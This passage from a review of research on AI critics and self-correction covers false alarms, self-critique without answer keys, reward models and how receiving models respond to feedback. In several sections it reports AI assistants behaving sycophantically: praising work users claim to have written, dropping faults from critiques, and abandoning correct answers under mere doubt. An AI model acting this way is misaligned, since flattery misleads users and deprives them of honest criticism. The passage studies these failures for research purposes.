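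Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false alarms. In nearly half (48%), the models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, as the comment about the stop does in the car problem. Supposed errors at boundary values accounted for 13% and misreadings of the task for 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so a rule against nitpicking would have prevented few of these false alarms. Requiring the critic to name a failing input would have challenged many of them.

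Jin and Chen propose such a check for code. A filter runs the original program and the critic's corrected version on tests to determine whether the objection was justified.

### Self-critique without outside information

A model that criticises its own work can often draw only on the knowledge that produced the mistake. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. They ran the procedure with and without an answer key. When they used the key, they stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, but they didn't show the key to the model.

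| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds, no answer key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key made false alarms impossible because no right answer went back for revision. Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-3.5 did worst on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Its wrong options often look relevant, so asking a model to review its answer may push it towards another option. GPT-4's results are less precise because Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 questions from each set.

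Huang and colleagues also found that some of the improvement credited to self-critique came from the prompts. In a writing task from the Self-Refine paper, the feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than the prompt for the first draft. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1. If a critic helps mainly by mentioning a requirement for the first time, the developer should add that requirement to the original instruction.

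Newer models do better, especially when they have something to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without tools or answer keys. The table shows results for two of them, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of Gemini 3 Pro on the last task. The last two columns are shares of all answers.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
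|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (logic puzzles) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| BBEH (reasoning, multiple choice) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, multiple choice) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

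In a SAT puzzle, the model has to satisfy a list of logical conditions all at once. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. The models fixed many wrong solutions and spoiled almost no right ones. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and gained only 1.2 points overall. Within BBEH, revision helped more on tasks whose answers AI judges rated easier to verify.

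These gains are weak evidence that written self-critique itself helps. The prompt for the SAT puzzles included an instruction to revise the answer, but none to critique it first. Stav and colleagues also did not test having the model answer the question again from scratch.

The gains for the Gemini Pro models may be small because reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Stav and colleagues suggest that these models may already correct themselves at that stage, which leaves less for a later review to find. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that accuracy in small models, including reasoning models, falls once self-correction passes a certain length. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from both self-correction and correction with outside sources, but the gains from outside sources were steadier.

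The claim that models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore too strong for current models on tasks with a built-in check. In the car problem, a model is more likely to find the error if it multiplies its answer by the travel time and compares the result with the distance than if it rereads its working and judges whether it seems right.

### Praise for the author

A critic's judgement can also shift with what the author seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original.

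Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. They measured how positive the feedback was, not which faults it reported, so some of the difference may be kinder phrasing of the same criticism. Kinder phrasing may do little harm to a model that has to revise the text, but if the feedback omits a fault, the model isn't told to correct it.

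Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on people's preferences. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features and estimated how much each affected which response people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of preference. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

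*Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew overly flattering updates. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quotes a developer's explanation that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened a signal that limited sycophancy. A critic that learns from authors' ratings of its critiques has a similar incentive to flatter, because authors may prefer praise to an accurate list of faults.

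Newer tests measure missing criticism more directly. The scoring guide in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) marks a response down if it uses praise to avoid criticism that the work needs. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) counts a failure to give honest negative feedback on flawed work as sycophancy, unless the user asked only for encouragement. *BASIL* (2025) cautions that when a test adds a user's opinion to the prompt, that opinion may contain real evidence, so a model that changes its judgement isn't necessarily flattering the user. In a code review, for example, a model should give more weight to "I ran this and it crashed" than to "I wrote this", which is little evidence of quality.

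A developer who connects two models can avoid most of these cues by giving the critic the instruction and the output without saying who wrote the output or whether they are proud of it.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

A model may approve its own mistakes for at least two reasons. It may favour text that resembles its own, a bias that Jin and Chen list among the known problems of AI judges. Or it may share the misunderstanding that caused the error. A model that treats a plain average as the right method will approve 45 km/h no matter who wrote it. Hiding the author's name can help with favouritism, but catching a shared misunderstanding takes a different critic or an outside check.

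OpenAI's code reviewer shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is lenient toward its own work. The reviewer and the Codex code writer share the same underlying model. The reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in code by Codex than in code by people, and authors acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests (proposed code changes) written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for those written by people. Leniency could explain both results, but Trębacz and colleagues suggest that bugs in the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. They think the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean direct measurement.

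Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were still better than smaller models at criticising their own summaries. A model's self-critique therefore needn't get worse as its writing becomes more convincing. Researchers could isolate favouritism by giving a critic the same outputs twice, labelled once as its own work and once as another model's. They could test for shared misunderstandings by comparing the critic with an equally capable one from another developer.

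### Wording that lets the receiver check the critic

No critic avoids all of these mistakes, so a critique should make it easy for the receiver to recognise one. For the answer of 45 km/h, a critic could write:

> Serious, almost certain: "(30 + 60) / 2 = 45" can't be the average speed. The car drives for 3 hours. At 45 km/h it would cover 135 km, but the round trip is 120 km.
>
> Minor, certain: The answer doesn't state how long each leg takes.
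>
> I found no error in the two speeds or the addition.

**Evidence.** The serious comment quotes the faulty step and gives a calculation that the receiver can repeat. The false alarm about the stop would be hard to write this way, because the critic would have to quote the sentence in the problem that mentions a stop. CriticGPT attached its comments to quoted code and still invented bugs, so the critic also has to show what goes wrong, for example by giving an input that makes the program fail or a source that contradicts a claim.

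The receiver can use a critic's confidence level to decide how carefully to check a comment before acting on it. The level is useful only if it matches the critic's record, so that about 80% of comments marked "80% sure" are right. Saunders and colleagues calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities instead of asking it to write a number. They asked the model whether a critique was valid and helpful, then divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They showed these scores to the people who used the critiques.

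The scores also helped with automatic revision. Revisions based on a critique seemed to beat revisions without one only when the researchers generated several critiques and used the one with the highest score. Generating eight revisions without critiques and choosing the best may have worked even better, so a developer with computing power to spare should compare the two methods.

Separating serious faults from minor ones lets the receiver fix the serious ones and leave the minor ones alone if a change might cause new problems. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, help from the model increased the number of criticisms at every level of severity, but minor ones increased the most. Developers can instruct OpenAI's code reviewer on how much to report, ranging from only the most critical and certain faults to as many findings as possible. For a model that can't easily judge importance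 itself, severity labels may be safer than one long unsorted list. None of these researchers tested the same comments with and without labels.

A critic should be allowed to report no error. Saunders and colleagues made their critic produce a criticism even when an answer was perfect, and used a separate judgement to decide whether to ask for one. Without that step, every right answer would get a false alarm. At the invented rates used earlier, a critic that always objects would lower the accuracy of a receiver that starts at 90% by about 25 points.

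Telling a model that its answer could be correct may not be enough. Huang and colleagues told models to "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect" and to report any serious problems, and accuracy still fell. Another prompt asked the model to verify its answer and explain. On school maths, Llama 2's accuracy fell less with this prompt, from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round, compared with 43.5% under the first prompt. On everyday knowledge, it fell more, from 64.0% to 24.0%, compared with 37.5% under the first prompt. After a second round, the verification prompt was the best of the three tested on both tasks, but Llama 2's accuracy was still more than 20 points below that of its first answers.

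Training can teach a critic when to approve. In Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, the critic goes through a solution step by step and labels each step correct or incorrect. If it finds an error, the receiver keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the solution from the faulty one. The researchers used the known answers to choose training examples:

| Final answer | What the critic reported | What the researchers did |
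|---|---|---|
| Right | No faulty step | Kept the critique |
| Right | A faulty step | Discarded it as a probable false alarm |
| Wrong | No faulty step | Discarded it as a missed error |
| Wrong | A faulty step, and the revision was right | Kept the critique and the revision |
| Wrong | A faulty step, but the revision was wrong | Discarded both |

The training data therefore included approvals as well as objections. After training, Llama-3-70B solved 91.7% of school maths problems at the first attempt and 93.3% after criticising and revising its own solutions. On harder competition problems, revision raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 57.8%. The critic was more useful there for filtering solutions before a majority vote. With 512 solutions per problem, discarding those it rejected raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.4%. A false alarm does less harm in a vote than in revision, because other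 solutions with the right answer usually remain.

The method has a weakness in the second row of the table. A critic is correct to report a faulty step even when the solution reaches the right answer, but Zheng and colleagues discard that critique along with the real false alarms. Their critic may therefore learn to approve bad reasoning whenever the final answer is right.

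## How the receiving model responds to feedback

Even when a critic finds an error and explains it correctly, the receiver may repeat its wrong answer, or try to follow the advice and fail. Some receivers instead drop a right answer as soon as anyone questions it.

### Wrong answers that survive good feedback

*Feedback Friction* measures how well a receiver performs under nearly ideal conditions. The critic sees the right answer, and a worked solution if the dataset has one. The receiver gets up to ten attempts at each problem and can reread its earlier attempts and the critic's comments. The researchers masked the answer so that the receiver couldn't simply copy it. The nine tasks were two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three of multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), five-digit multiplication, and multiplication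 in base 16.

The researchers compared three levels of feedback. The lowest was only a verdict, "The answer is wrong!" At the middle level, a copy of the receiving model read the right answer and explained the error without revealing that answer. At the highest level, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same information. The table shows how many percentage points final accuracy rose when GPT-4.1 mini's explanations replaced the verdicts.

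| Receiver | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

On AIME, Maverick finished at 73.3%. The test has 30 problems, so its improvement of 26.7 points amounts to eight of them.

On GPQA, Maverick finished at 96.5% with explanations and at an inferred 86% or so with verdicts alone. The second figure is surprisingly low because each question has four options, so a receiver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest. On the other two multiple-choice tests, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after being told they were wrong.

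Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. On AIME, even the best receivers' final scores were 15% to 25% below the accuracy of an ideal receiver that used all the feedback. On GPQA, they were 3% to 8% below. Two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% on multiplication in base 16.

### What counts as resistance

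To find out why some problems stayed unsolved, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read Claude's failed exchanges and assign a cause to each. It attributed most failures to resistance, meaning that the feedback was good but Claude didn't incorporate it.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
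| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the other failures came from poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample, but the paper doesn't give the number of problems behind each share. The highest shares are probably based on very few problems. A six-to-one split among seven problems would give 85.7% and 14.3%, and AIME has only 30 problems, most of which Claude solved. The shares of 63% to 72% come from larger tests and are more reliable.

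"Resistance" also covers both receivers that ignore the advice and receivers that try to follow it and can't. In one example, Llama-4-Scout answers that the Third Agricultural Revolution began with wheat. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback is to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first, and Scout answers wheat again. The researchers class this as resistance, but the feedback contains no fact that would lead Scout to another crop. When the answer is masked, a critic can explain little about a question that only tests memory, but it can discuss the method for a maths problem, so the failures on AIME are better evidence that receivers can't use a real explanation.

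The researchers looked for the cause of resistance and found no support for four explanations:

- **Confidence.** The probability that a model gave to its first answer predicted whether that answer was right, but not how much the model would improve.
- **Familiarity.** Accuracy on PopQA showed no consistent link with how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the subjects in the questions.
- **Long reasoning.** Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
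- **Stubborn questions.** Different models failed on different problems. At least one of the three Llama models left 29 GPQA questions unsolved, but all three failed on only two of them.

These checks rule out simple versions of each explanation, mostly for Llama models. They don't show what does cause the problem.

Raising the randomness of the receiver's output after each attempt made almost no difference. The researchers then had it generate 25 answers each time, removed those that had already failed, and chose at random from the rest. Forcing the receiver to try something new in this way improved scores a little, though not to the target. The receiver could already see its failed answers, so blocking repeats with a program worked better than giving it a written record of them.

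The models in this experiment date from late 2024 and early 2025. Newer receivers do better but still leave some errors uncorrected. In an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, where the feedback often included instructions for fixing the planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash failed to resolve 4.4% of them. The tests differ, though, because Gemini had only one attempt.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models several attempts at puzzles with different levels of feedback. GPT-5-Thinking had the highest success rate, 68%, with feedback that suggested what to do. But when it was prompted to reason step by step, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, which both reached just by continuing from saved progress when prompted again. More informative feedback can therefore fail to help a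 recent model, at least on puzzles that require long plans.

### Right answers that a doubt overturns

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a receiver changes its answer too easily. In its FlipFlop experiment, a model answered a classification question, a simulated user questioned the answer without discussing the problem itself, and the model had to confirm or change it. Across 67,640 conversations with ten models, every model lost accuracy. The paper reports that models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy on average, although its results by model average slightly lower.

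| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a doctorate in linguistics, disagrees and asks "Are you sure?" | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
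| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

The models were somewhat more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, so expressing doubt did prompt some useful checking. But firmer wording made them change more answers, both right and wrong. A critic that only suspects an error should therefore ask a question rather than assert that the answer is wrong.

GPT-4 was more selective than most models about which answers it changed when challenged. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but 88.4% of its first answers were right. Even if every changed wrong answer became right, GPT-4 would gain about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and lose about 9. At those rates, a challenge would help only if fewer than about 74% of its first answers were right.

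These models are now three years old, and their first answers had a median length of only ten words. A model that has written out a long calculation may have more reason to stand by it. Few studies directly test how current models respond to a wrong but detailed critique. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), in which models play students with a particular misconception and receive feedback. They changed their answers almost equally often whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception. Weaker models responded more to the presence of detailed feedback than to its meaning, while stronger ones often changed their answers whatever kind of feedback they received.

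The task makes this hard to apply to critics. A strong model can already give the right answer and is only simulating the misconception, so it may be reverting to the answer it would have given anyway. The results for weaker models are more worrying because they suggest that a detailed false alarm could have the same effect as a detailed correction.

A receiver can fail by keeping a wrong answer or by abandoning a right one. *Feedback Friction* doesn't measure how often feedback turns right answers into wrong ones, because it sends only wrong answers back for revision. The FlipFlop challenges contain no criticism for the receiver to evaluate. Neither test alone shows whether a receiver can tell a sound critique from an unsound one. To test that, researchers would have to give it sound and unsound critiques of both right and wrong answers.

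### Larger critics and larger receivers

A developer who wants better revisions can replace the critic or the receiver. Kim and colleagues tested both options on 1,000 writing tasks. In five comparisons, they kept the same receiver and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. In four others, they kept the same first draft and critique and replaced a smaller receiver with a larger one. The table shows the range of changes on a ten-point scale.

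| Change | Rating of the critique | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger receiver | None (same critique) | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Judges rated the larger critics' comments higher every time, but receivers didn't follow them more closely. Kim and colleagues conclude that a larger critic doesn't reliably give a fixed receiver more useful feedback. But the gain rose in all five comparisons. A rise of 0.15 on this scale equals 1.5 points on the 100-point scale used elsewhere in the paper, which is about as much as Qwen3-8B gained in total from gpt-oss-120B's critiques. So a larger critic can be useful, but its higher ratings are a poor predictor of how much it will help.

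The larger receivers' gains also call for caution, because these models were rewriting drafts by smaller models and might have improved those drafts without any critique. The rise in adherence is better evidence that the larger receivers could use the feedback more fully.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a martial-arts story that Qwen3-8B had to revise. Another copy of Qwen3-8B suggested adding a rival and showing how the hero's journey affects the village. The receiver made most of these changes and scored 8.75 for adherence. The larger Qwen3-32B suggested changing the symbolism, the villain's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together. Judges rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the receiver adopted only scattered parts of it and scored 3.50 for adherence.

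In another case, a larger critic proposed a complete redesign of a love poem, including a 14-line limit, but the revision grew to 17 lines. In a third case, the critic asked for named recent studies in a report on quantum computing. The receiver added names, but its citations were poorly supported. A critic shouldn't ask for facts that the receiver can't look up.

The researchers chose these cases because the larger critic's feedback was rated higher but followed less, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is. But they suggest that a critic writing for a small model should propose separate, local edits rather than a plan whose parts depend on one another.

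A weak receiver can also neglect whatever the critique leaves out. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), Llama 3 8B listed the limitations of research papers, received a judge's comments and wrote a second list. Its coverage of the known limitations fell by 12.62 points. According to the paper, the feedback led the model to polish its earlier points instead of looking for new ones. For this sort of task, the critic should state what to look for beyond the existing list.

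### What the critique adds to a second attempt

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how much of the gain from an immediate revision came from the critique itself. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts, which had a starting score of 72.33, under different conditions. They counted every revision, including those that made the draft worse.

| What the receiver got | Gain (points out of 100) |
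|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of another draft | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B's critique | +1.49 |
| Trained 8B critic's critique of the right draft | +2.78 |

The receiving model achieved about a third of the largest gain without any critique. A generic critique added almost nothing to that, and a critique of another draft did slightly worse than no critique. The trained critic's comments had the same style and source whether they were written for the draft being revised or for another one, so the 2.23-point difference between those two conditions must come from how well the comments fit the draft.

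The large untrained critic added only about half a point to what the receiver could do by itself. Without the first row, a developer might have credited that critic with the whole 1.49.

### Rewarding a critic for changes the receiver can make

Kim and colleagues rewarded the trained critic with the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAISCORE), a judge model's overall score for the draft, critique and revision together. The score is high only if the critique identifies an important fault, the receiver acts on it and the revision lessens that fault. If the critic writes "Check your reasoning" about the car problem and the receiver happens to find the right method, the critique should score low even though the revision is excellent. A correct critique that the receiver can't act on should also score low.

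The critic, itself a Qwen3-8B, writes four critiques of the same draft, and the receiver revises the draft once with each. The training method, GRPO, then compares the four scores:

advantage of a critique = (its score − mean of the four scores) ÷ standard deviation of the four scores

If the scores are 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes critiques like the first more likely and those like the last two less likely. Because the draft and the receiver are the same each time, a critique can't score well just by being attached to an easy draft.

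Once the critic has improved, the receiver trains on revisions made with the critic's feedback. The two models can also take turns training. In each of three rounds, the critic trains with the current receiver, then the receiver trains on 2,000 pairs of a draft and a better revision. Alternating is meant to account for changes in the receiver's faults as it learns and its growing ability to follow harder advice. The table shows the quality of the first drafts that the trained receiver writes without critiques.

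| Source of the critiques used in training | WritingBench | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.33 | 81.89 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 75.41 | 82.51 |
| 8B critic trained once with TAISCORE | 75.96 | 82.63 |
| 8B critic and receiver trained in turn | 76.72 | 83.15 |

The trained critic beat a critic about fifteen times its size, but only by half a point on writing and about a tenth of a point on research reports. Training in turn added a little more on both.

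People saw a clearer difference. Three university students compared unlabelled responses to 50 writing prompts. By majority vote, they preferred responses from the receiver trained with the TAISCORE critic on 35 prompts, and those from the receiver trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on seven. They also preferred responses produced after training in turn to those produced after training once, by 36 prompts to five. These results are encouraging, but the group was small and the prompts covered only writing.

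The reward depends on a judge model's guess about why a draft improved. Kim and colleagues checked the original judge, gpt-oss-120B, by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. The two models shared a top choice on 89.5% of prompts, counting ties, and agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one model, but both models could share a bias towards critiques that sound convincing. Scoring a revision made without a critique alongside the other four would give the judge a baseline.

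### Critics tailored to one receiver

A critic trained with one model may work less well with another if useful feedback depends on the receiver. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each with a different receiver, then used all three to produce training material for Qwen3-8B.

| Receiver that the critic trained with | Rise in Qwen3-8B's score (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.63 |
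| Qwen3-4B | 2.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 |

All three critics helped, and the matched one helped most. The untrained gpt-oss-120B produced a rise of 3.08 points, more than either mismatched critic. A developer who can't train a critic with the model that will read its comments may therefore do better with a large general model than with a mismatched critic.

The experiment has only one final receiver, so it can't establish that matching caused the difference. The best critic had also trained with the largest receiver. A 3B model carries out good advice badly, so the critic trained with it may have learned to give worse feedback for any receiver. Testing all three critics on Llama-3.2-3B would help, because the critic trained with that model should do best if matching matters. The main training results also come from one family of models and two kinds of task, creative writing and research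 reports.

### Training receivers with and for feedback

Some training methods use critiques to make the receiver's first answers better, so that it no longer needs them. The Critique-GRPO method of Zhang and colleagues works this way:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and a checker or critic supplies a critique and a reward for each.
2. If all the answers are wrong, the model revises each one using its critique.
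3. The method selects a few revisions, taking right ones first, and adds them to the original answers.
4. Training raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. It gives extra weight to right revisions in words that the model was unlikely to produce by itself.

In the last step, the model learns to produce the revision from the question alone. With an ordinary reward, there is nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails, so the critique is meant to help the model reach a right answer it couldn't find unaided. Zhang and colleagues added their changes to ordinary GRPO one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

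| Training method | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.2% |
| Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model | 42.7% |
| With one random revision added per question | 43.3% |
| With right revisions chosen first | 44.0% |
| With extra weight on unfamiliar right revisions | 47.1% |

Adding critique-guided revisions alone accounts for only 0.6 points. The largest gain, 3.1 points, comes from changing how the model learns from the revisions, with the critiques unchanged. The gains aren't independent, because without critiques there would be fewer correct revisions to learn from. But a developer who copied only the critiques would probably get little of the benefit. The source of the critiques also made little difference. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% after training on its own critiques, 68.3% with GPT-4o's, and 63.8% with ordinary GRPO.

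*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the comment as part of the prompt. The model is trained to reproduce existing outputs, each from a prompt that puts the comment the output received, critical or favorable, before the original instruction. For example, it learns to produce a clumsy program when the comment is "correct but inefficient". After training, the user supplies the comment they would like the answer to receive, such as "The generated code is functionally correct, efficient, and compact", and the model should produce an output that fits it.

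In symbols, the trained model π gives output o a probability of

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

where π_ref is the original model and the last term is the chance that output o would receive comment c. Suppose a model answers the car problem correctly 30% of the time, and otherwise says 45 km/h. A critic writes "correct and clear" about 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Asked for an answer that deserves this comment, an ideally trained model would be right with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or about 87%. If a flattering critic praised 40% of the wrong answers as well, the figure would drop to about 46%. False praise does direct harm here, because it teaches the model that a faulty answer is what praise refers to.

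In a second stage, the model is prompted to write answers that would earn praise, receives new comments on them, and trains again with those comments attached. Luo and colleagues report that in early experiments the method matched or beat strong score-based methods, including GRPO. The approach suits comments that describe an output's qualities better than comments such as "change the third line", because the model never sees the earlier draft.

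Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, train the receiver to read feedback and use it over several attempts. Their tasks have requirements that a program can check, such as writing a sentence of exactly six words. After each attempt, the program states which requirements the output broke and gives it a score. The reward for the whole exchange is the best score in it:

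r = max(s0, s1, …, sK)

The training method CORGI rewards a model for its best attempt. A model that writes two words, then five, then three gets the reward for five, so it can try something different without losing credit for a good earlier attempt. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model made one attempt and saw no comments. At test time, every model received the same feedback, with up to ten attempts for Llama 2 and twenty for Llama 3.

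| Model | Training | Success on trained tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 68.8% | 55.4% |
| | Reward only | 70.7% | 52.4% |
| | With feedback | 74.6% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.3% | 84.2% |
| | Reward only | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| | With feedback | 90.8% | 85.2% |

Using feedback seems to be partly a general skill, because training with it also helped slightly on tasks the model hadn't practised, by about three points for Llama 2 and one for Llama 3. In the printed examples of new tasks, the CORGI model changed its answer until it succeeded, while the other models kept repeating an unsuccessful answer, much like the receivers in *Feedback Friction*. The CORGI model did better only after it received feedback. On the first attempt, ordinary training did as well or better.

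CORGI's critic is a program that doesn't raise false alarms, and the exchange ends once an output is perfect. The receiver never has to defend a correct answer, so it has no chance to learn to recognize a mistaken critique. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns of the same problem in methods that train a model on an instruction, a critique and the resulting revision. If every revision in the training data follows the critique, the model may learn to follow wrong critiques too.

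The remedy is to train the receiver on some exchanges in which it should keep its answer. *ReCrit* does this by mixing supportive and neutral comments with opposing ones. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which a user challenged the model's answers. This reduced its loss of accuracy under challenge by about 60%, but it still gave up some right answers when asked only "Are you sure?"

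## Critiques written to support a score

A grader that writes a critique before scoring can base the score on that critique. Researchers can test whether this makes scores more accurate without revising any answers. They show the grader two answers to the same question, one known to be better, and count how often the better one gets the higher score, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Writing first and scoring second

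An ordinary reward model reads the question and answer once, without writing anything, and a small added component called the reward head turns the model's internal state into a number. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a grader that keeps the model's ability to write. CLoud reads question x and answer y and writes critique c. The reward head then uses all three to produce the score r(x, y, c).

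CLoud's training has three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, writes critiques of a better and a worse answer to each question, and the grader learns to imitate them.
2. The grader writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the larger model's.
3. The reward head learns to score the answers with the grader's own critiques in view, while the grader keeps practising its writing.

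The third step uses a standard formula for the probability that the grader prefers the better answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of better answer − score of worse answer))

If the grader scores the 40 km/h answer 1.5 and the 45 km/h answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and P is about 73%. Training pushes P towards 100%. No step checks whether a critique would help anyone revise the answer.

On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of answers, CLoud beat a score-only grader by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.84 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The benefit was smaller when the graders chose the best of sixteen answers. CLoud's choices beat another model's answers more often than the score-only grader's choices did, by 1.84 points with the smaller model and 0.89 with the larger one.

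The second training step was essential. Ankner and colleagues also trained a reward head on critiques from the larger 405B model, then tested it on the grader's own critiques. The small grader lost 5.60 points of accuracy, more than it had gained from writing critiques. The large grader lost 3.03 points, about half its gain. The 405B model presumably wrote better critiques, but they differed from the ones the reward head was given at test time. A critique that supports a score therefore also has to suit the reward head that uses it, even when both come from the same model.

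### Filtered critiques and written principles

CLoud was trained with a stronger model's critiques, an advantage the score-only grader lacked. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their grader, Critic-RM, learns from critiques by the model it is built on, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the average provisional scores agree with the known preference. The model then either summarises the ten critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two. Training focuses first on writing critiques and later on scoring.

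The score-only grader reached 86.4% on RewardBench, compared with 89.6% for Critic-RM with summarised critiques and 90.5% with ranked ones. Most of the improvement came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to more than 94%. On ordinary chat, where the score-only grader reached 98.3%, both Critic-RM versions did slightly worse.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a grader that writes principles for judging the question before it critiques any answers. It then criticises each answer against those principles and finally gives scores from 1 to 10. For the car problem, a principle might be "The method must take account of the time spent at each speed." In reinforcement learning, the grader earns +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 if it doesn't.

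Principles help only if they are good. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with its own. It scored 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. The reinforcement learning is meant to teach the grader to write such principles without outside selection.

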